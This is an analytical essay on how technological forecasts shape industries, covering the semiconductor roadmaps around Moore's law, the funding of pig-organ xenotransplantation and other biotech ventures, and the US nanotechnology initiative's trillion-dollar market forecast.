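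Memory capacity quadruples at each step. Making features 30 per cent smaller halves each component's area, so a chip with four times as many components would have to be twice as large. Under the roadmap, the chip could grow by only about half, and designers had to make up the difference. The working groups also divided up the processing cost, allotting 35 per cent to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. A company planning a lithography machine for 1998 could therefore work out that the machine had to print features of 0.25 thousandths of a millimetre for about $1.33 per square centimetre.

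This is an unusually exact example of van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, because a general promise of progress became a specification for each supplier. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the American government used it to help set research priorities. After the 1997 edition, industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined their American counterpart to produce international roadmaps.

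The groups that updated the roadmap in 1994 assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. According to Spencer and Seidel, many experts doubted this, but they could not agree on how much progress would slow, so the assumption stayed. This suggests that an industry can keep planning around a target that many of its experts doubt if they have no agreed alternative.

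Few promises could be used as a target in this way. Engineers can count the components on a chip and measure the width of its lines, so a supplier and a customer rarely have to argue about whether a product meets the target. People who design benchmarks for automated alignment research can't avoid such arguments so easily. The roadmap also specified the quantities that popular versions of Moore's law left vague. A new generation of chips came every two or three years, which gave companies a chance to correct a bad plan before they had based a decade of work on it. Everyone could also see which companies had failed, as when American firms were late with the 64K chip and customers bought Japanese ones.

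### A prophecy or a sales tool?

Mollick thinks the law gradually became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore told him in 2005 that he doubted anyone was planning a business around the forecast in 1975. In Mollick's account, the industry's pace became closely identified with Moore's law only by the mid-1980s, after Japanese competition had made that pace hard to avoid.

Lécuyer (2022) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore deliberately created the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell Fairchild's and later Intel's chips, and beat other companies. Intel could keep up the pace only if other firms developed the right materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and later established the roadmaps. He also argues that their management of the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

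Moore's recollection that nobody was paying attention is weak evidence against this, because he gave it 30 years later and Lécuyer could also draw on Moore's papers. The Computer History Museum's timeline entry *2015* likewise says the forecast began as a way to encourage customers to design computers around the newest chips. But a sales pitch can have no effect, and if few people outside Fairchild and Intel took the forecast seriously before 1975, belief in it can't explain much of the industry's growth up to then. The forecast is therefore least likely to have been self-fulfilling in the decade when it was most impressively right. Moore also had inside knowledge, since the last point on his 1965 graph stood for a chip that Fairchild hadn't released yet.

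The two accounts fit together fairly well for the later decades. Moore, like Biggs's British drivers, understood that the pace rested on shared expectations, while many others took the law to be a fact about technology. Mody observes that even the heads of chip companies were largely locked into the law, because they believed their competitors and collaborators were.

### The learning curve

Walden Rhines, the former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, thinks this attention to belief is misplaced. His alternative is the learning curve, which Van Gerven (2023) describes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. As manufacturers gain experience with a product, they use less labour and material per unit. The usual formula for the cost of one unit is *c* = *aN*⁻ᵇ, where *N* is the total number ever made, and *a* and *b* are constants. Every doubling of *N* cuts the cost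 by the same percentage.

If production grows steadily, progress over time is steady too. Suppose each doubling of *N* cuts the cost by 30 per cent, and *N* doubles every year. The cost then falls by 30 per cent a year, and a plot of cost against time looks like Moore's law, whether or not anybody predicted it.

Rhines concludes that cheaper computing was more or less inevitable, and the history of electronics gives him good evidence. When he plots the cost of a switch against the total number ever made, with both on logarithmic scales, the points form one straight line from vacuum tubes through separate transistors to chips. The decline therefore began before Moore made any forecast. Solar cells, batteries, DNA sequencing and the products of most manufacturing industries have also become cheaper in a regular way, and none of these declines was caused by a forecast as famous as Moore's. On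 this view, as van Gerven puts it, even Soviet engineers cut off from the West would have achieved exponential cost reductions.

The straight line is less decisive than it looks, because causation can run both ways. Experience makes chips cheaper, but lower prices also increase sales and therefore production. Belief could also work through the learning curve, since companies build large factories only if they expect to sell the output. And a formula based on total production has no dates, so it can't explain why ten suppliers were ready in the same year. It would also be worth checking whether solar and battery makers had influential targets of their own before counting them as industries without a prophecy.

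Rhines's account probably better explains why costs fell at all. The shared target better explains why new generations arrived at such regular intervals, and it may have made them arrive sooner. On the belief-outcome curve, chips would have had a good chance of improving even if belief were low, and a somewhat better chance as belief rose.

### Evidence from the speed-up and the slowdown

If belief sets the pace, a new target should change it, whereas if learning sets the pace, it should change only when production grows faster or slower.

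Something like this test took place in the 1990s. New generations of manufacturing technology had typically arrived every three years. In 1992 SEMATECH decided to aim for shorter intervals, and by the end of the decade the interval had fallen to two years. The 1994 roadmap had scheduled features of 0.13 thousandths of a millimetre for 2004, but manufacturers introduced them in 2001. The timing supports the idea that the target sped up the industry, but Korean and Taiwanese competitors were also growing stronger in these years, and demand for personal computers had surged. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordinating research from the effect of simply announcing a faster schedule.

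He also reports that the 1999 roadmap called for a return to longer intervals and the industry ignored it, which is hard to explain if the published schedule set the industry's pace. Each company may instead have been acting on what it expected its rivals to do, whatever the document said. That explanation is reasonable, but to test it researchers would need evidence of what managers expected, such as internal plans from the time, because the roadmaps alone don't show this.

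The 1992 roadmap covered only mainstream silicon chips, so comparing them with chips made of other materials may be a cleaner test of whether the roadmap mattered. If it did, silicon chips should have pulled further ahead after 1992 than the growth in their production can explain.

Belief in Moore's law could not prevent the later slowdown. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In the early 2000s, as their dimensions fell below 100 nanometres (one ten-thousandth of a millimetre), electrons began to leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. Mack writes that every further reduction in size then involved trade-offs. The industry had expected a new kind of lithography, using extreme ultraviolet light, to arrive as early as 2004. It was still waiting in 2015, despite having a roadmap and a strong incentive to get the machines on time.

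Rising costs were also offsetting part of the gain from smaller transistors. Mack estimated that over the previous decade the cost of each square centimetre of finished silicon had risen by about 10 per cent a year, while the area of a transistor had shrunk by about 25 per cent a year. A transistor still became about 17 per cent cheaper each year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If the cost of silicon had risen by a third each year instead, the saving would have disappeared.

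The industry associations ended the international roadmap in 2016, more than a decade after these difficulties began, so loss of faith in the roadmap can't have caused the slowdown. It seems more likely that the physical and financial limits made a single timetable less useful. By then only a handful of companies were making the most advanced chips, and they could coordinate with their suppliers directly. The promise continued in a revised form. In December 2022 Intel described its next steps towards a trillion transistors "on a package", which can hold several chips.

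## Pig organs for human patients: how biotech firms raise money on future value

Xenotransplantation is the transplanting of organs, tissues or cells from one species into another, now mostly from pigs into people. Companies that hope to supply pig organs have raised money since the early 1990s without an approved organ to sell. Unlike chip makers, they have had no current product to sell while they developed the next one, and no check every few years on whether they were on schedule. Many scientists had given up on the field by 2000, but surgeons have since revived it.

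### The trials that were due in 1996

The need for organs is undisputed. According to IT之家's *美国58岁女子移植猪肾满一年成全球最长存活者，无严重并发症且不用透析* (2026), about 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, surgeons transplanted only about 26,000 last year, and an average of 12 people a day die waiting.

Surgeons had tried animal organs long before the 1990s. In 1963 and 1964 Keith Reemtsma, working in New Orleans, gave chimpanzee kidneys to 13 patients. Most died within weeks, though one lived for nine months. The idea then fell into disrepute until genetic engineering revived it. Pigs are easy to breed and their organs are about the right size, but human blood contains antibodies against a sugar on the surface of pig cells. The antibodies attach to the organ's blood vessels and activate complement, a group of blood proteins that destroys foreign cells. This reaction, called hyperacute rejection, can kill an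 organ within minutes.

In the early 1990s, researchers learned to breed pigs carrying human genes that inhibit complement. Based on its animal experiments, the Cambridge company Imutran expected to begin clinical trials in 1996.

The trials did not begin. When researchers overcame hyperacute rejection, slower immune reactions destroyed the organs. In 1997 British virologists also showed that viruses built into pig DNA could infect human cells in a dish. Brown and Michael point out that the risk of rejection arises because pigs are too different from people, and the risk of infection because they are too similar.

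By then the promise had affected regulation, patients and laboratory animals. One British regulator told Brown and Michael that his committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist because everyone expected whole organs, although pig cells might also have been useful in the brain. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the technology until they learned about the obstacles. Brown (2003) adds in *Hope Against Hype* that the expected benefits served to justify experiments on monkeys that were among the most severe allowed under British law. A member of the regulatory body thought people often underplayed the harm to the animals and "grossly overestimated" the benefits.

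Novartis, the Swiss drug company that owned Imutran, withdrew its funding almost overnight, just as reports of concealed negative findings leaked out. Brown explains the suddenness with van Lente's idea that, as doubts grow, a technology's advocates have to speak more confidently to keep their supporters, until they can't keep it up and expectations collapse all at once. This is plausible, but a sudden end to funding is weak evidence for it, because managers can lose confidence gradually over several years and still cancel the project on a single day.

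### Remembering an old future

Brown and Michael studied the field soon after this collapse. They read documents going back at least two decades, interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy makers, and held focus groups with members of the public. They asked the interviewees how expectations had changed and encouraged them to compare pig organs with newer fields such as stem cells.

They coined two terms for what they heard. "Retrospecting prospects" means recalling what people once expected of the future. "Prospecting retrospects" means using such memories to argue about what will happen next. A surgeon who says that everyone in 1992 thought pig kidneys were nearly ready is retrospecting a prospect. If he adds that investors should therefore be wary of stem cells, he is prospecting a retrospect.

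The interviewees largely agreed that pig organs had once seemed close, but they disagreed about what to conclude from that. One prominent researcher remembered heart surgeons who talked as if everybody would get a pig heart at the age of fifty. A regulator recalled that whole organs had seemed "just round the corner". A kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology of pig organs admitted that he and many colleagues had not realised how long the work would take. Yet he expected stem cells to move "quite quickly", because he thought putting a pig's kidney into a person went against basic biology and using human cells did not. The chair of a kidney patients' organisation said patients also thought stem cells had overtaken pig organs.

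A researcher at the Roslin Institute, where scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, expected stem cell research to run into the same obstacles. He said scientists in both fields needed money and were under pressure to exaggerate.

The surgeon gave a biological explanation for the failure of pig organs, and the Roslin researcher gave a social one. The social explanation applies more easily to stem cells, the next technology, because stem-cell researchers also need money, but it can't show how hard the biology will be. Brown and Michael add that such comparisons are themselves performative. Investors may stay away if a respected scientist warns that history is repeating itself, or invest if he says that this time is different.

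They also found that the popular story of early optimism followed by obstruction, which is much like the hype cycle, is circular. People take high hopes as a sign that a field is young, then explain the high hopes by the field's youth. To avoid this, a researcher needs some other measure of a field's age, such as years since the first experiment or the number of patients treated.

Their own evidence has a related weakness. People recalled the hopes of 1992 after the collapse, when disappointment may have led them to exaggerate how optimistic everyone had been, perhaps especially everyone else. The researcher who remembered the talk of pig hearts at fifty said he had never understood why people were so hopeful. Interviews from both periods would have been better evidence, though the forecast of trials in 1996 at least dates from before the disappointment.

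### The certainty trough

The surgeon's confidence in stem cells fits a pattern that MacKenzie described in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who build and test a guidance system have doubts because they know which tests went badly and which assumptions they had to make. Officials who rely on the system are more certain because they see the results but few of these problems. People who oppose the missile or favour a rival weapon also have doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work, the line starts high for the engineers, dips for the officials and rises for the opponents. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

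For pig organs, immunologists who had watched transplants fail were at one end of the graph, hopeful patients and officials were in the trough, and animal advocates were among the doubters at the other end. Brown and Michael redraw the graph to show change over time. As problems become public, patients and officials learn what the immunologists already knew, so the trough narrows and fewer kinds of people remain certain. The kidney patients' associations, for example, had left the trough by the time of the interviews. A person can also be close to one technology and far from another, which may be why a surgeon who had learned to be cautious about pig kidneys was still hopeful about stem cells.

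The scientists closest to the work often made the boldest public claims, which is an obvious problem for the model. Brown and Michael answer that one scientist can have two roles. For example, an immunologist might have had three failures she can't explain in her last eight transplants. At a laboratory meeting, she is a researcher and talks about the failures. At a meeting with investors, she is an entrepreneur using her results to raise money, and she talks about the five successes with a user's certainty. She can do both without lying or feeling any contradiction.

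This answer preserves the model but could make it impossible to test. If every confident scientist counts as an entrepreneur and every doubtful one as a researcher, no interview could provide evidence against it. A fair test would compare what the same scientists write about the same experiment for different audiences. Brown writes that journal articles usually include alternative explanations, while press releases drop most of the qualifications and announce a "breakthrough". Laboratories help to write those releases, so journalists aren't solely to blame for the exaggeration.

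### How a company without a product can be worth money

Promissory value is present financial value that rests on expected future products and not on current sales. Suppose a company has nothing but a pig-kidney project. If the project succeeds, the company will be worth 2,000 million in ten years, and if it fails, nothing. Investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, so 2,000 million in ten years is worth about 771 million today (2,000 ÷ 1.1¹⁰). If they put the chance of success at 10 per cent, they will pay 77 million for the whole company. (The example leaves out the cost of development.)

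If a good result in monkeys persuades investors that the chance of success is 30 per cent, the company is then worth 231 million, although it still has no kidney to sell. Its value can also rise for reasons unrelated to its research. If interest rates fall and investors accept a return of 5 per cent a year instead of 10, a company with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth 123 million instead of 77 million.

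Kean Birch, who studies the economics of science, emphasizes this second kind of change. In *Rethinking Value in the Bio-economy* (2017), he argues that the value of biotech companies comes from how managers and investors value a company and its patents as assets, rather than being inherent in cells or genes. In *Assetization* (2020), Birch and Fabian Muniesa define an asset roughly as something people can own or control, trade, and treat as a source of future income.

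The anthropologist Kaushik Sunder Rajan, who did fieldwork in India and the United States for *Biocapital* (2006), puts more weight on storytelling. He argues that biotech companies sell a vision of the future to raise the money that might make it real, so dismissing hype as simply false misses its purpose. The two accounts are compatible, because an investor needs a story to arrive at the 30 per cent and a formula to turn it into a price. But Birch is probably right that little of this is peculiar to biology. A loss-making software company can sell shares the same way. Biotech differs mainly in how long investors may have to wait to learn whether they were right.

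During that wait, some people can sell their shares at a profit. Brown and Michael argue that entrepreneurs benefit from an immediate rise in the share price, while the burden of later failure usually falls on investors, patients and policy makers. If the founder of the pig-kidney company owns a fifth of it, her stake grows from about 15 million to 46 million when the company's value rises from 77 million to 231 million. If she then sells half her stake, she keeps about 23 million even if every kidney later fails.

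But the buyers' losses don't prove that she misled them. At a true success rate of 10 per cent, an investor could buy ten such companies for 771 million in total, lose everything on nine and receive 2,000 million from the tenth, earning the 10 per cent a year that he wanted. The complaint is stronger if the whole group of companies does badly. Gary Pisano, a professor at Harvard Business School, found in *Science Business* (2006) that publicly traded biotech companies had roughly broken even as a group over three decades, and had lost heavily if Amgen, the largest, was excluded.

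Unlike investors, who can spread their money over many companies, patients can't spread their hopes. Brown quotes people with Parkinson's disease who had heard of one breakthrough after another and then heard no more about them. One wished scientists would keep such news to medical journals until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use.

The company deCODE wanted to search Icelanders' genes for the causes of disease, and it also raised money from them. The government pressed for ordinary Icelanders to be able to buy shares before the stock-market listing, and many invested large sums. By 2002, according to Brown, the shares had lost more than 90% of their original value. The research still had some value, since Amgen bought deCODE for $415 million in 2012, three years after its bankruptcy, but this didn't help the Icelanders who had bought the early shares.

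A 1995 American act shields companies from many investors' lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, if the companies warn of the risks. Brown reprints the small type from a January 2000 press release in which the parent company of the gene-sequencing firm Celera invoked this "safe harbor". United Therapeutics (2026), a maker of pig organs, did the same in a press release of April 2026. Without such a rule, companies might tell investors nothing about their plans, for fear of a lawsuit over every missed date. But the rule also means that investors can seldom hold a company to its promise in court, even though they bought shares because of it.

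### 23andMe

A more recent example is 23andMe, a Californian company that sells DNA tests by post. It went public in June 2021 by merging with a shell company backed by Richard Branson, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. That was some 14 times its sales in the previous financial year, which were about $244 million, and it had never made a profit. Investors hoped that its database of customers' genes would lead to new drugs. Later that year the company was briefly worth around $6 billion.

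Few customers had reason to buy a second test, and the drug research was expensive. In 2023 hackers obtained information about 6.9 million customers. The company closed its drug research in November 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. A non-profit led by co-founder Anne Wojcicki then bought nearly all of the company's assets for $305 million, about 9 per cent of its 2021 valuation.

23andMe's value was only partly promissory, because the company had a working product that millions of people bought. Test sales could justify part of the $3.5 billion valuation, but the rest depended on the promise of drugs and repeat business. Customers also carried a risk that shareholders, who could sell their shares and be done with the company, did not. The bankruptcy raised the question of who would own the customers' genetic data.

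### Did biotechnology transform the making of drugs?

Judging whether the money produced enough medicine requires looking at the whole industry rather than single companies. Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin did this in *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (2004). They cited a French drug bulletin that assessed biotech medicines between 1986 and early 2004 and found only 16 that were more than a minimal improvement on existing treatments. The American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved 53 new drugs of all kinds in 1996 but only 17 in 2002, about as many as 20 years earlier, although companies were spending several times as much on research.

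Hopkins, Martin and colleagues (2007) extended the argument in a longer article with the same main title. They attributed the disappointing output partly to bottlenecks. Finding genes linked to disease faster gives a company more possible drug targets, but establishing which targets matter in patients remains slow. They concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and in small steps, as earlier major technologies had, and that governments had based policies on a revolution that was not happening.

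Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that, across the drug industry, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this pattern Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because it is the reverse of the chip industry's progress under Moore's law. Many people believed in new drugs and funded the research, so belief and money are evidently not enough to produce steady progress.

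The counts have improved since. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, and the world's best-selling drug in 2024 was a biotech product, the cancer antibody Keytruda. This is consistent with Nightingale and Martin, who expected slow growth and not permanent failure. But it shows that their figures for 2002 came from an unusually bad year, and that a reader who took them as a final verdict on biotechnology would have been wrong, as were the promoters who had promised quick results.

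### The return of pig organs

Research on pig organs revived because scientists could change many genes at once. The gene-editing method CRISPR, which dates from 2012, made it much easier to disable the pig genes for the sugars that human antibodies attack. United Therapeutics uses pigs with ten edits, some of which add human genes. Pigs from its competitor eGenesis have 69, most of which disable viruses built into the pig genome. The eGenesis pigs address both risks that held the field back in the 1990s.

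In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient for the first time. The table lists some of the transplants since then.

| Date | Organ and hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Heart, University of Maryland | Patient died after two months |
| September 2023 | Heart, University of Maryland | Patient died after nearly six weeks |
| March 2024 | Kidney, Massachusetts General | Patient died of a heart problem after nearly two months |
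| April 2024 | Kidney, NYU Langone | Surgeons removed it after 47 days |
| November 2024 | Kidney, NYU Langone | Surgeons removed it after 130 days |
| January 2025 | Kidney, Massachusetts General | Surgeons removed it after 271 days |
| November 2025 | Kidney, Massachusetts General | Still working after a year |

At least ten patients have received pig organs, made by United Therapeutics, eGenesis and the Chinese company Clonorgan Biotechnology, according to *Пациентка впервые прожила больше года с генно-модифицированной свиной почкой* (Лищук, 2026). One recipient is Molly Falco, a 58-year-old mother of two from New Hampshire. KSL's *'I was willing to try anything'* (2026) reports that she has been in hospital a handful of times over the year and still gets out of breath on stairs, but feels less sick than she did on dialysis.

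The times in the table are getting longer, and doctors have learned from the failures. The kidney removed after 271 days had developed tiny blood clots, so the surgical team is adjusting its drugs. But one patient whose kidney still works after a year is very little evidence of how the next hundred will do. More than nine in ten kidneys from human donors still work after a year, and many last for over a decade. Leonardo Riella, who leads the kidney research at Massachusetts General, told reporters that it was too early to celebrate.

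Clinical trials should provide larger numbers. United Therapeutics plans to give pig kidneys to 50 people in its EXPAND trial, according to registry data published by Veeva. The first group is six patients at two hospitals, and NYU Langone Health describes a design that requires a 12-week wait after the first transplant. Once all six have reached 12 weeks, an independent committee reviews the results and decides whether the trial continues. *New Hampshire Man Doing Well After Experimental Pig Kidney Transplant* reports that the FDA has also allowed eGenesis to give kidneys to 30 dialysis patients aged 50 or over. Vohnoutka (2026), in *'I'm Amazed Every Day'*, expects larger trials to begin in January 2027.

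Hearts are further behind. In May 2026, according to United Therapeutics, the FDA cleared a first trial, which will start with no more than two patients. Livers are at an even earlier stage. AP reported in 2025 that Chinese researchers had tested a pig liver in a brain-dead person.

The promise has also become smaller. Surgeons in the early 1990s imagined routine pig hearts and a limitless supply of organs. Doctors now describe the pig kidney mainly as a bridge that keeps a patient off dialysis until a human kidney is available. Tim Andrews, whose pig kidney lasted 271 days, received a human one in January 2026, according to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*. Falco hopes to do the same. A bridge can spare patients years of dialysis and may save some who would have died waiting. But these patients still need a human kidney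 in the end, so pig kidneys would reduce the shortage only if they lasted as long as human ones.

### Could anyone have paid for this differently?

Defenders of biotech finance reply to critics that someone has to pay for development before there is anything to sell. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to develop, and only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. If investors paid only for finished products, small companies could not develop any.

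United Therapeutics can pay for pig organs out of present sales, but those sales go back to investors who once paid for a promise, so the example supports the defenders more than it first appears to. The company first sold shares to the public in 1999, three years before it had an approved drug. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $833 million, including $504 million from its lung drug Tyvaso, according to *What United Therapeutics (UTHR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Rich, 2026). In October it opened a plant in Houston for the commercial production of pig organs. *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs* (Adkison, 2026) describes the plant as its third such facility. No regulator has approved the organs yet. If they fail, the company will have wasted a great deal of money but will still have a lung drug to sell.

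This reply justifies paying some of the money in advance, but not all of it, and not on just any terms. Investors can release money in stages and decide beforehand which results will stop the project, much as the EXPAND trial pauses for review after six patients. Founders can still sell shares early at a high price, but staging limits how much others can lose before the next result.

The history of the field also shows the risk of declaring a technology dead. The Roslin researcher told Brown and Michael that pig organs would need new people with robust technologies and that this was not going to happen at that time, but he left open a possible "phase two". It came roughly 20 years later, in much the form he had described.

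It is harder to tell whether pig organs reached patients because some people had kept believing in them. The pig-breeding company Revivicor, formed in 2003 from the remains of an earlier biotech firm, kept going when money was scarce, and United Therapeutics bought it in 2011, before CRISPR was available. In January 2022, surgeons transplanted a gene-edited heart from a Revivicor pig into a patient. This suggests that even a little belief, at the low end of the belief-outcome curve, can keep a project going until better tools arrive. But eGenesis started only in 2015, when CRISPR was already available, and one of its kidneys was in a living patient by March 2024, a month before the first kidney from a Revivicor pig. The people who kept believing may have brought heart transplants forward by about two years and kidney transplants not at all. Even this comparison is uncertain, since eGenesis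 could draw on what others had published in the meantime.

IT之家 reports that Falco's doctors hope to have an approved product for some patients in about five years. That would be around 2031, some 35 years after Imutran expected its first trials. An investor who put in £1 in 1996 would need about £28 back by then to earn 10 per cent a year. Pig organs may eventually work, despite what some people concluded around 2000, but kidney patients were right to stop expecting one in the foreseeable future.

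## Nanotechnology: a trillion-dollar forecast and the public money it drew

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at sizes between about 1 and 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. At this scale some materials react more readily, conduct better or change colour. Chemists, biologists and chip makers all work with structures this small, so "nanotechnology" became an even wider umbrella term than "membrane technology". In 2000 its American promoters forecast a market of $1 trillion a year by 2015.

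### Who made the forecast

The promise champion was Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in American universities. In *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, Roco (2023) recalls proposing a national programme at the White House in March 1999 on behalf of several agencies. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The White House then sent Congress the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), subtitled "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution".

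The trillion-dollar figure came from an NSF workshop later that year, and the NSF published it in March 2001. That was too late to explain why Clinton launched the Initiative, although the figure could help to defend later budgets. In his slides, Roco (2012) describes it as an estimate based on a study in more than 20 countries, with sales growing by about 25 per cent a year and doubling roughly every three years. He puts sales in 2000 at about $30 billion. Five doublings in 15 years bring that to $960 billion (30 × 2⁵). Growth of 15 per cent a year would have brought it to only about $244 billion, so the forecast depended heavily on the growth rate, and there were hardly any recognised nanotechnology products from which to estimate one.

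Others soon repeated the number without its assumptions. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* describes consultants competing to produce the largest forecast, with Lux Research predicting $2.9 trillion by 2014 and Cientifica $2.95 trillion by 2015. Cientifica also attributed a forecast of 200 million jobs to the NSF, whose actual figure was 2 million. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) reports that the trillion-dollar market was still the standard justification in funding requests.

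### What the trillion dollars included

In 2014 Lux reported that sales had passed $1 trillion in 2013, two years earlier than forecast. In a notice reprinted by Lab Manager, the NSF presented this as an answer to critics of the forecast and offered journalists interviews with Roco.

Lux counted the full price of every product that contained nanotechnology. Nanowerk gives the example of a $100 dose of a drug containing 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, which would add the full $100 to the market. In Lux's forecast for 2010, pure nanomaterials made up $3.6 billion of about $1,500 billion, or roughly a quarter of one per cent. Lux also counted sales from established materials and processes. These accounted for 92 per cent of the $158 billion in sales it estimated for 2004, according to a review by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

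Counting only the 10 cents would be wrong too, because the drug might not work without its nanomaterial. A better measure is how much the nanomaterial adds to the price. If the dose would sell for $80 without it, nanotechnology has added $20. But economists would have to estimate that amount for thousands of products, and Roco says the value of the components is hard to separate from the value of the devices containing them.

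Estimates for the United States depend heavily on the method. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023) reports a census figure and a study that the Initiative commissioned from the Parnin Group, a consultancy.

| Estimate | What it counts | Annual sales |
|---|---|---|
| Census, 2017 | Firms that describe nanotechnology research as their main business | $42 billion |
| Parnin, 2022 | Firms that clearly belong to nanotechnology | $67–83 billion |
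| Parnin, 2022, with chips | The same firms plus the semiconductor industry | $268–297 billion |
| Roco, 2020 | Whole products that need nanotechnology to compete | About $750 billion |

The largest figure is 18 times the smallest, and growth between 2017 and 2022 can't account for much of that.

Chips matter so much here because they count as nanotechnology once their features are smaller than 100 nanometres. In its 1992 roadmap, written years before the Initiative existed, the chip industry scheduled features of that size for 2007. A large part of the forecast market would therefore arrive if Moore's law continued, whether or not anyone believed in nanotechnology.

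The worldwide figures are also uneven. Roco gives $335 billion for 2010, less than a quarter of what Lux had forecast, and then $1,190 billion for 2013. A change in what the surveys counted seems more likely than sales more than tripling in three years. His employment figures don't provide a separate check, because he calculates them by assuming one worker for every $500,000 of sales, which gives 2.38 million workers for 2013.

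So the forecast came true by the measure its supporters used, and that measure was loose enough to make success likely.

### The budget and the label

The Initiative has no central fund, so its total is the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* and the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026).

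| Fiscal year | $ million | Fiscal year | $ million | Fiscal year | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 464 | 2007 | 1,424 | 2013 | 1,550 |
| 2002 | 697 | 2008 | 1,555 | 2014 | 1,574 |
| 2003 | 760 | 2009 | 1,702 | 2015 | 1,488 |
| 2004 | 989 | 2010 | 1,913 | 2024 | 2,248 |
| 2005 | 1,200 | 2011 | 1,847 | 2025 | 2,122 |
| 2006 | 1,351 | 2012 | 1,857 | 2026 (request) | 1,449 |

A stimulus law added $511 million in 2009. Funding from 2016 to 2023 came to roughly $20 billion, which seems to include almost $5 billion of emergency spending during the pandemic. The total since 2001 is nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request.

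Other governments followed quickly. Japan and South Korea announced programmes in 2001, and the European Community, Germany, China and Taiwan did so in 2002. By 2005 about 80 countries had some nanotechnology activity, which Roco attributes partly to the American example. He is not a neutral judge, but the order of events supports his claim.

Money on this scale gave scientists a reason to describe their work as nanotechnology. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, observed that the term grouped together existing research in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry, and that scientists often found it limiting as well as useful. Agencies could also relabel work. NASA reported $19 million of nanotechnology spending for 2015 and $80 million for 2024, partly because it had begun to count a science division it previously left out. In 2023 the label covered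 small-business research on anti-fog coatings for spacesuit helmets, power storage for missile defence and peptides for controlling invasive ants.

It is harder to say how much of the growth in research was renaming. Roco counts papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and finds 11.5 times as many in 2020 as in 2000. But a chemist who adds "nano" to the title of a paper she would have written anyway raises the count as much as one who starts a new line of research. One of the keywords that finds the most papers is "quantum", which physicists were using long before the Initiative. To separate new work from renamed work, someone would have to compare what the same laboratories did before and after the funding began.

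### The machines that dropped out

The American engineer Eric Drexler had first made the word "nanotechnology" popular with a much stranger promise. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom and destroy cancer cells in the bloodstream. He also warned that machines that copied themselves could consume everything around them, a danger later known as "grey goo".

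In *Time Matters*, Selin (2006) used 17 interviews, many from 2002, to examine when people expected nanotechnology to deliver. Entrepreneurs planned about five quarters ahead. The head of NASA's programme allowed 10 to 15 years just to turn existing knowledge into products. A director of a Californian initiative said people in politics were more willing than scientists to name a date. The same person could also switch between timescales, for example running a company as if the future were unpredictable, then showing investors a smooth curve like Moore's law.

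According to Selin, Drexler was excluded from the field because his promises created expectations that his colleagues would have to meet. He was thinking at least 20 years ahead, while they were thinking less than five years ahead. They attacked his vision, and he lost his reputation as a result.

Different time horizons are only part of the explanation, because some critics thought the machines would never work. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinner who supported the Initiative, argued that the "fingers" of such a machine would be made of atoms, making them too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his design needed no such fingers, and that living cells already build complex molecules with molecular machinery.

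Funders didn't have to settle the argument, because their definition of nanotechnology required control of matter at a certain size, and coatings, catalysts and chips could all meet it within the life of a grant. When Congress gave the Initiative a legal basis in 2003, it asked for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, rather than of Drexler's machines. Drexler did much to excite the public, but market forecasters left his machines out too, since nobody could price them. They reached a trillion dollars by counting products such as sunscreen and computer chips.

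### Revolutionary for funders, ordinary for regulators

Arie Rip noticed that promoters describe nanotechnology in two ways. When they want support, they call it revolutionary and say it covers a huge range of research. When someone raises risks, they say it is nothing very new. Van Lente, Coenen and colleagues call this a dual repertoire in *Expansions of Nanotechnology*. Pierre-Benoît Joly, a French researcher on innovation, describes the same pattern in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (2010). Promoters tell investors and patent offices that a technology is a breakthrough, but tell worried citizens that it just makes familiar things smaller.

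The two descriptions don't have to conflict, because the field is broad enough that a new kind of carbon tube may be revolutionary while a finer pigment is ordinary. The pattern is a problem only if the same people describe the same material both ways. Regulation is a partial test of this, since a company that tells investors its particles behave in entirely new ways should also have new behavior to report to regulators.

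Britain ran a voluntary reporting scheme for engineered nanomaterials from 2006 to 2008 and received 13 submissions. The American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its own in January 2008. A year later 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and the agency estimated that these reports left out about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials probably on sale. Only four companies had agreed to take part in more detailed testing.

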